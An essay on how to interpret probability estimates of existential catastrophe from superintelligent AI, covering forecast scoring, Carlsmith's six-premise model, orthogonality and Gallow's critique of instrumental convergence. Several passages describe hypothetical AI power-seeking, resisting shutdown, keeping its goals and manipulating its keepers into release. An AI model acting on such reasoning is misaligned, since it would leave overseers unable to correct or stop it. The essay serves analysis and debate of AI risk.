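# What laypeople and experts can know about the outcome of superintelligent AI

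## What is being predicted and what a probability of it means

A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet, though several companies are trying. People who work on, study or fear such systems disagree about what would follow. Some expect an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. Others think this very unlikely. Many of them state their view as a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. A person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom), and the figures people give range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

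The subject reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what their builders intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger added that present models carry little risk. The worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

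The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported that he said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and, in the same answer, that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear what makes 10% reasonable and 1% foolish.

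### What the number refers to

A figure like Hubinger's depends on whether and when anyone will build superintelligence, what it will do, how companies and governments will respond, and which outcome counts, by what date. Two people can agree on 10% and disagree about nearly all of these things. Suppose one of them gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other is certain that it will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. Proof that superintelligence was a year away would move the first person from 10% to about 50% and leave the second at 10%.

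Even a forecast that the technology will arrive depends on how it is defined. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters there put the probability at 96%. But the answer would be judged by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and a system can pass those while falling well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96% figure but don't think it means much.

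The outcomes being predicted vary more than the definitions of the technology. Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use. Forecasting studies often ask about an AI catastrophe, an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. Such an event would kill over 800 million people, but it need not be existential, because some seven billion could survive and might recover. Loss of control means that AI systems decide what happens and people cannot take that power back. It might kill nobody at first, and it could be an existential catastrophe even if less than a tenth of humanity died.

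Public statements do not always distinguish between these outcomes. Coxon did so in interviews collected by International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, saying that current models pose no extinction risk, that people could lose control of AI by the end of 2027, and that everyone could then die by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that doesn't specify an outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists that figure beside Hinton's and Elon Musk's. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board. Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that most people "could" then die. This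 is a conditional forecast, which concerns the probability of one event if another happens. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano also sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, but that remark includes no number and concerns a different event from Hubinger's.

Hinton has given similar probabilities for different outcomes. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports an interview in which he gave 20% for catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In September 2026 his figure was 10–20% for catastrophic harm, with no date, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. In October he gave 10–20% for extinction within the coming decades, in a Guardian interview summarised in DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. Extinction is only one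 kind of catastrophic harm, so it should be less likely than catastrophic harm overall, unless almost every catastrophe ends in extinction. Hinton has a fair answer to this. He has called the numbers gut feelings and told the Guardian that they were meant to convey a serious danger, not to predict anything. The figures are good evidence of how worried he is, but comparing them with anyone else's would tell us little.

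The probability that experts give to danger from AI can vary widely with the wording of the question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one panel's answers to several questions in May and June 2026. The median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Moving the deadline to 2100 doubled both figures, and moving it to 2030 cut them to 0.08% and 1%. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the panel's estimate of the danger from AI as either 62% or less than 0.1%, depending on the question it chose.

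News reports also sometimes change a prediction's deadline. The summary above Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "this decade", although the article itself has it right. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% falls before the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as the systems improve. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026) reports that Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s could agree with Huang about 2030 and with Hubinger about 2036, even though the two seem to contradict each other.

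### Where a probability comes from

Once the event and the date are fixed, there are three ways to estimate the probability. The simplest is to count past cases. An insurer who wants to know the chance that a driver will crash looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases considered similar enough to supply a base rate. Choosing the class takes judgment even here, and AI as Normal Technology suggests that the choice might shift an insurer's estimate by 20% or so, which is tolerable for selling insurance.

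When an event has never occurred, a trusted model can sometimes be used to estimate its probability instead of a count of past cases. No recorded asteroid strike has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, combined with some physics, help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The method works because the system is purely physical. No one has a comparable law relating an AI's ability to the chance that people lose control of it.

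The remaining interpretation is that a probability expresses personal judgment. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a person who sees a 50% chance that a meeting will waste their time. The number expresses how confident they are, based on the agenda and who is coming rather than on a table of past meetings. It has to be consistent with their other beliefs, so the chances of a useful meeting and a useless one must add up to 100%. Under this framework, that is the only requirement, and the number does not have to match any frequency in the world.

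Every p(doom) is of this last kind. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reported Huang's complaint that a forecast does not become scientific by coming from a scientist. He is right, and the point applies equally to his own estimate of zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers guesses that should not guide policy, though they do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. Calling them guesses is a little hasty, because a judgment can draw on partial counts and models, and some people's judgments about elections and wars have proved reliable. An outsider needs a way to tell whether a p(doom) is a reliable judgment.

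### Risk and deep uncertainty

A person who rolls a fair die knows the odds but not the result, which is risk in the strict sense. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. A single percentage does not show which of these situations it describes.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, and 5/12 if each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not. Without either assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. None of these answers is a mistake, and they differ only in what they assume about the hidden sides. With superintelligence, most of what determines the outcome is unknown.

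Lohn therefore proposes splitting an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The ordinary probability is then C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who admits to knowing almost nothing. A government would want to know which kind of expert was advising it. Lohn concedes that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable, and would now have to make up two numbers instead of one.

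Lohn's formula makes sense of Hinton's answer. Under the formula, a probability of 1% requires 99 times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it, so someone who thinks nobody has such evidence can reject 1% without claiming to have measured 10%. A sceptic can reply that if a stranger announced that aliens will probably land within ten years, most people would start from a very low probability and wait for evidence, however little they knew about aliens. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about whether people should start by presuming that a new kind of mind is safe or that it is dangerous.

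Uncertainty about which view is right can also raise an honest estimate. A forecaster might be 90% sure that the chance of extinction is 0.01%, but leave a 10% possibility that the worried camp is right and the chance is 10%. The weighted average is about 1%, a hundred times the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, hold that we can neither prove nor disprove these imagined futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of an undated warning, but if a forecast has a deadline, people can check whether it came true once the deadline passes.

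### Grading a forecast

According to the columnist Tim Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by requiring each forecast to have a deadline and be tied to something objective. A forecast is resolved once its outcome is known. With enough resolved forecasts, one can check a person's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10% should occur. A single event cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, since an event given a 10% chance can happen without refuting the forecast.

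A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. In the two standard rules, p is the stated probability and a lower score is better.

Brier score = (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Take a forecast of 10%. If the event happens, the Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the logarithmic score is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. If it does not happen, the Brier score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and the logarithmic score is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Here are the same sums for two lower forecasts:

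| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Both rules give forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If the real chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect an average Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic penalty is also smallest when p equals q. The rules differ in how they penalize false certainty. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite and no later forecast can repair the average, while the Brier penalty is only 1.

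Hubinger's forecast, read as exactly 10%, would score 0.81 if AI has killed everyone by September 2036. A forecast of 1% would score 0.98, which is worse, but nobody would be alive to compare them. If people are still alive, Hubinger's forecast would score 0.01 and the 1% forecast would score 0.0001. The lower forecast therefore does better whenever anyone is alive to compare the scores, however great the danger really was. Survival also wouldn't show whether humanity had been safe or lucky.

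One way around this is to score people on other questions and trust the best of them on extinction. AI as Normal Technology shows how little those scores can reveal about skill at forecasting rare events. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the logarithmic score needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better, and the Brier score needs a trillion. If they answer the same questions, much of the effect of luck cancels out and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than any person will make.

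Forecasts of smaller disasters are more practical to check. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses that start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives and rise to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to observe the smaller losses, and if a forecaster keeps getting those wrong, there is little reason to heed its forecasts of the larger ones. Getting the smaller ones right is weaker evidence, because we may learn little about a system that can outwit everybody from one that can disrupt a power grid.

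### Who gives the estimates

AI researchers are the largest expert group to have been asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. These researchers know how the systems work, but expertise in image recognition, for example, gives them no special insight into how governments behave in a crisis. Safety researchers such as Hubinger study how AI might escape human control and how to prevent it. They have thought hardest about the question, but many chose the field because they were already worried about it.

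Laboratory staff see AI systems before the public does. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers there think AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years, and that senior employees tend to worry more. This is his impression of his colleagues and isn't based on a count. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports his remark, along with computer scientist Wendy Hall's suspicion that some of the messaging is marketing ahead of stock market listings.

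Superforecasters are people with a top record on forecasts, mostly geopolitical, that resolve within months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought them together with domain experts, who were chosen for their knowledge of a subject and not for forecasting skill. Only the superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy. The public has neither that record nor the technical knowledge, but it would bear the consequences. It is not always the most worried group. On the 2026 panel, members of the public gave a 35% chance to the event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. The expert groups also disagree widely with one another about the largest catastrophes. Lohn cites one study in which a worried group's estimate was 250 times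 that of a sceptical group.

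## Predicting the behaviour of a mind more capable than ours

None of these groups has watched a superintelligence act. If nobody can foresee what a more capable mind would do, a low p(doom) is as groundless as a high one. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known case that nobody can, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such machines could design better machines, and that progress would then be faster than at any time in history. He compared the change to the rise of humans, who can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection, which is how animals mostly adapt. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

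Vinge first encountered the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. By 1993 he thought science fiction writers in general had run into an "opaque wall across the future".

Yet the same essay makes many forecasts about superintelligence, so Vinge didn't hold that we can know nothing about it. He expected competition to defeat any ban on the technology. He thought a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find "helpful advice" that led them to set it free, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. He was more cautious about minds that differ from ours in kind as well as speed, since running a dog's mind faster would not give it human insight.

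### Predicting the result without the moves

The usual reply to Vinge appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. Because they built a program that outplayed them, they could not predict every move, but they still knew that it would try to win.

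A thought experiment shows that these are separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose you play Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down a probability for every legal move. Now replace Deep Blue with a program that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat the random player. A move you thought unlikely is bad news if Deep Blue makes it, because it has probably found something you missed. From the random player, it is probably a blunder. (None of this applies to noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no opponent can improve on it.)

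Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extend the point from chess to the world in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the example of Stockfish, a much stronger modern chess engine. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve whatever it is aiming for.

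The book calls the predictable parts of the future "easy calls". For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each of its molecules will be in ten minutes. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, lists forecasts that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as easy calls, including that Stockfish would beat you at chess, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that it would kill everyone. Quirk accepts that it could defeat us but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to. This difference is easy to miss in the chess analogy, because a chess engine always tries to win.

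### What the chess forecast relies on

In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained that he could predict Kasparov would beat a lesser grandmaster because he knew what Kasparov was trying to do. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction but can predict that they will reach the airport. The passenger has to know that the friend wants to get there and can find the way. One reader added that Kasparov's record of beating other masters shows that he can win. The forecast also relies on the rules of chess, which are fixed and known to both players.

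There are no past results for superintelligence. Present AI systems have track records, but researchers dispute how far these carry over to much more capable ones. The rules are also only partly known, since the laws of physics will still hold but nobody can list all the actions they allow. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, pointed out that a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's next move still knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice can also turn the computer off. A superintelligence would act in the same world as the people who might turn it off, and could plan for them trying to do so.

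Real conflicts, unlike chess games, also don't start with the two sides equal. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses the example of AlphaZero, a chess program with an estimated rating of about 3,500, against about 2,500 for a grandmaster. If a pawn is worth some 200 rating points, losing its queen would cut AlphaZero's rating to around 1,500, and the grandmaster should win easily. This is a rough extrapolation, and a program trained to play from behind might do much better. But some handicap must be decisive, because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly argues that intelligence is not the same as power in the real world. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would narrow a hostile system's options, and so would other AI systems that monitored it.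 Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those other systems on their side.

Another objection is based on chaos, the tendency of tiny differences in some physical systems to grow until forecasts fail. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that even a superintelligence could not recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable. This limits long-range plans, but an agent that can correct its course doesn't need to foresee everything, just as a thermostat can hold a room at 20°C without a weather forecast.

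A more important problem with the chess argument is that it leaves out the AI's goal. If a superintelligence wanted to serve people, the same argument would imply that it would succeed at that too. Greater ability makes an AI more likely to get what it wants, but we can't infer from that ability whether we would like the result.

### Two claims about goals

In *The superintelligent will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of it in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Excellent weather forecasters tend to agree because they are all predicting the same sky, but excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will not come to share an aim. Making a machine more capable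 therefore tends to correct its false beliefs but not its goals.

Orthogonality is a good reason not to assume that a more intelligent machine will be kinder. It doesn't make an unkind machine likely, because it is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable each one is. On its own, it leaves a forecaster worse off than in chess, where the opponent's goal is known, because almost any goal remains possible.

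Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is meant to make a forecast possible anyway. He argues that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because having them would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of π could use more computers, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

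In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily seek resources just because they would help it get what it wants. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because they would have to give up too much in the attempt. A machine that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at its goal if it stopped to gather resources. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. I think he is only partly right, because greater ability would reduce the time an attempt takes and its risk of failure whatever the agent wanted.

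### What random desires would lead to

Gallow then tests the claim on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. A number D(W) measures how well each possible world W satisfies her. The value to her of an act A is her expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability she gives to W if she does A, and the sum runs over all worlds. Gallow treats each D(W) as an independent random draw, with the same average for every world and equal chances of falling above or below that average by any given amount. The worlds are detailed enough to include the act itself, so Sia may care about what she does as well as the results.

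If Sia has two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the world's computers and the other is to carry on calculating. With n options, the chance that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so at least 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. But Gallow does find three biases.

If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution and she has at least three options, she tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with one certain outcome is a single random draw. The value of an act with four equally likely outcomes is the average of four draws, which varies half as much, so the certain act is more often the best option and also more often the worst. Gallow sees no general reason why gathering resources should leave less to chance, and thinks that Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind.

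She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires now would make her certain to take the first. If she keeps them, she can take whichever prize she likes better, so she gets the better of two random draws. If she changes them, she gets only one draw. When all three draws come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

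Finally, Sia favours acts that may lead to more choices later. If she is offered five prizes one at a time and must stop when she takes one, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits. This tendency can lead her to risk her own survival. Gallow imagines offering her either guaranteed survival, which ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette, after which she gets the same offer again if she lives. All else being equal, she is more likely to play roulette, because it can lead to more choices.

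Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but that doesn't make extermination likely.

The weak point of the analysis is its assumption that Sia's desires are random. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, and says that training an AI for a task might make it want to do that task. Companies want agents that can finish long and difficult projects, and money, computers and time help with most of those. An AI trained this way could be more drawn to resources than Sia, but also more likely to want what its builders intended. The model leaves out both effects, so it refutes a proof that catastrophe is the default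 without showing that catastrophe is unlikely.

Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what it wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the case that worries Bostrom. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of convergence, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and argues that none is strong enough to support the case for existential risk. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not even require agents to keep their goals.

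*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence from premises about an agent's continued operation, without assuming any distribution of goals. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Any p(doom) estimate based on convergence therefore has to get the size of the incentive from another source.

### What undecidability proves

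Two theorems in computer science rule out a general method for predicting what every program will do, which may seem to prove that prediction is hopeless. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

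Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "attack". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, hides its output, and prints "attack" if and only if P stops. Running the checker on the new program would then tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P, so no such checker can exist.

But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. Anyone can see that a program whose single instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack". Engineers have proved much harder things about particular compilers and operating systems, which they wrote with the proofs in mind. The theorem applies to all programs, however capable, and gives no probability that any one of them is dangerous. With modern AI, the practical obstacle is that training produces hundreds of billions of numbers, and, as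 Kraus notes, nobody can read off from them how the system will behave. Even someone who knew all of the system's outputs would still have to work out their effects on the world.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in a paper on the unpredictability of AI that people cannot predict all the actions of a smarter agent. If they could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is smarter. This is the same as the Deep Blue argument. However, someone with a copy of a chess program and enough time can predict its moves by running it, even if they are bad at chess. The argument also concerns only exact actions, and leaves open whether we can predict their results.

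### From "nobody knows" to fifty-fifty

Some people conclude that if nobody knows whether humanity would survive superintelligence, the chance must be 50%. They are using the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities:

| Outcomes treated as equally likely | Chance of extinction |
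|---|---|
| Everyone dies; someone survives | 1/2 |
| Everyone dies; people survive but lose control; people survive and keep control | 1/3 |
| Everyone dies from disease; from weapons; from starvation; someone survives | 3/4 |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to 8.3 billion | about 1 in 8.3 billion |

Each row of the table reflects the same ignorance. We could also give each person an independent 50% chance of survival, and then about half of humanity would live and extinction would be practically impossible. The faces of a fair die are physically alike, which is a reason to count them as six equal possibilities, but we have no comparable reason to choose one row over the others.

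The same problem affects arguments that count goals, such as the argument that a superintelligence will probably have a goal that leaves no room for people because most possible goals leave none. Whether most goals do so depends on how one counts them, just as Gallow's even odds depend on how he draws desires. Physicists can say that the ice cube will melt because they have a tested way of counting the arrangements of its molecules, but nobody has a tested way of counting the goals an AI might have. Training also does not make every goal equally likely.

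## Arguments that combine several steps into a risk estimate

One way to estimate the risk of catastrophe is to break the path to it into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. Unlike counting possible goals, this yields a probability. A widely discussed example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

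Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The estimate excludes harm that people do to one another with AI. The systems have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, but they need not be superintelligent. They also have to make and carry out plans, and to understand what they could do with more power. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

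### Six premises

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the chance that a premise and all those above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek unintended power than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
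| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He takes the first figure from forecasts of AI progress and does not argue for it in the report. His main doubt about the second is that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any of them being an APS system. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But builders only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he expects testing to expose many of the systems that do. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of everyone losing power permanently.

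In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't say in it which premises' probabilities he had changed, but raising the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 78% would be enough to bring the estimate above 10%. Someone who was certain of the first two premises and kept Carlsmith's original probabilities for the rest would get 9.9%. Now that several companies are trying to build such systems, many people would rate those two premises as more likely than Carlsmith did in 2021.

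Small changes to all the premises have a large combined effect. If every figure were ten percentage points lower, the product would be about 1.6%. If every figure were ten points higher, with the last capped at 99%, it would be about 12.5%, nearly eight times as much. Few people could say whether their confidence in something like the third premise is 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith used his own low and high figures, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind.

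### Whether splitting an argument lowers the answer

Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but people disagree about whether forecasters can estimate those probabilities accurately. Yudkowsky thinks they usually can't, and calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination.

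By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. As Arbital acknowledges, Trump's success doesn't prove that the 2015 estimate of 2% was too low, since unlikely things happen. The estimates for the last two stages were more clearly wrong. A candidate who has passed the first four is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of passing the fifth should be much higher than first estimated.

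A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six stages on the way to catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance. Each stage then has a 55% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives a 2.8% chance that all of them happen. But if the first stage happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second has a 77% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 87% chance, and by the same reasoning the rest have about 90% each. The true chance of all six is 27%, almost ten times higher.

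A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates before the convention to avoid the contested finish in Silver's sixth stage. Carlsmith accepts that omitted routes make his figure a lower bound. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

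The other complaint is that people avoid extreme numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares pointed out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near 50%. Six premises then give a result of about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a product of this habit. He found signs of it in his own estimates, which were 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

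Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before, so the number of premises doesn't seem to explain his answer. This is weak evidence, though, because he had already settled on 5% and was trying to be consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Soares proposed a better check, which is to treat survival as the outcome that requires several steps. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Multiplying moderate-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but a person who finds both them and Carlsmith's plausible has contradictory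 beliefs and has to decide which to give up.

In his replies Carlsmith agreed that one should look for a common cause that would make several premises true together, such as very rapid progress or incompetent governments. But he argued that long chains aren't always misleading, because some predictions require many things to happen. The chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny, and splitting it into parts shows why. The difficulty of the technical problem also has little to do with how soon APS systems arrive or how well governments respond, so the probabilities of those premises shouldn't all rise and fall together.

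Other people worry about the opposite error, which is to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although adding details can never make a story more likely. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency. Kamala Harris becoming president was at least as likely as Biden being removed from office and Harris becoming president, because she could also have won an election. People who judge the more detailed claim more likely commit the conjunction fallacy. A vivid account of an AI that escapes, copies itself and builds a weapon may persuade people in the same way, and listing its steps separately is a good way to guard against this. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go".

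Splitting an argument into stages can show how uncertainty accumulates, but a forecaster may then estimate the later stages without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* discusses a blogger's optimistic estimate with five stages, and notes that even a 90% chance at each gives only 59% overall, while 80% gives about one in three. Those totals are right if the stages are that uncertain. The arithmetic can't show whether the forecaster has taken the earlier stages into account, but anyone can ask why a late stage is still only 50% likely if all the earlier ones have happened.

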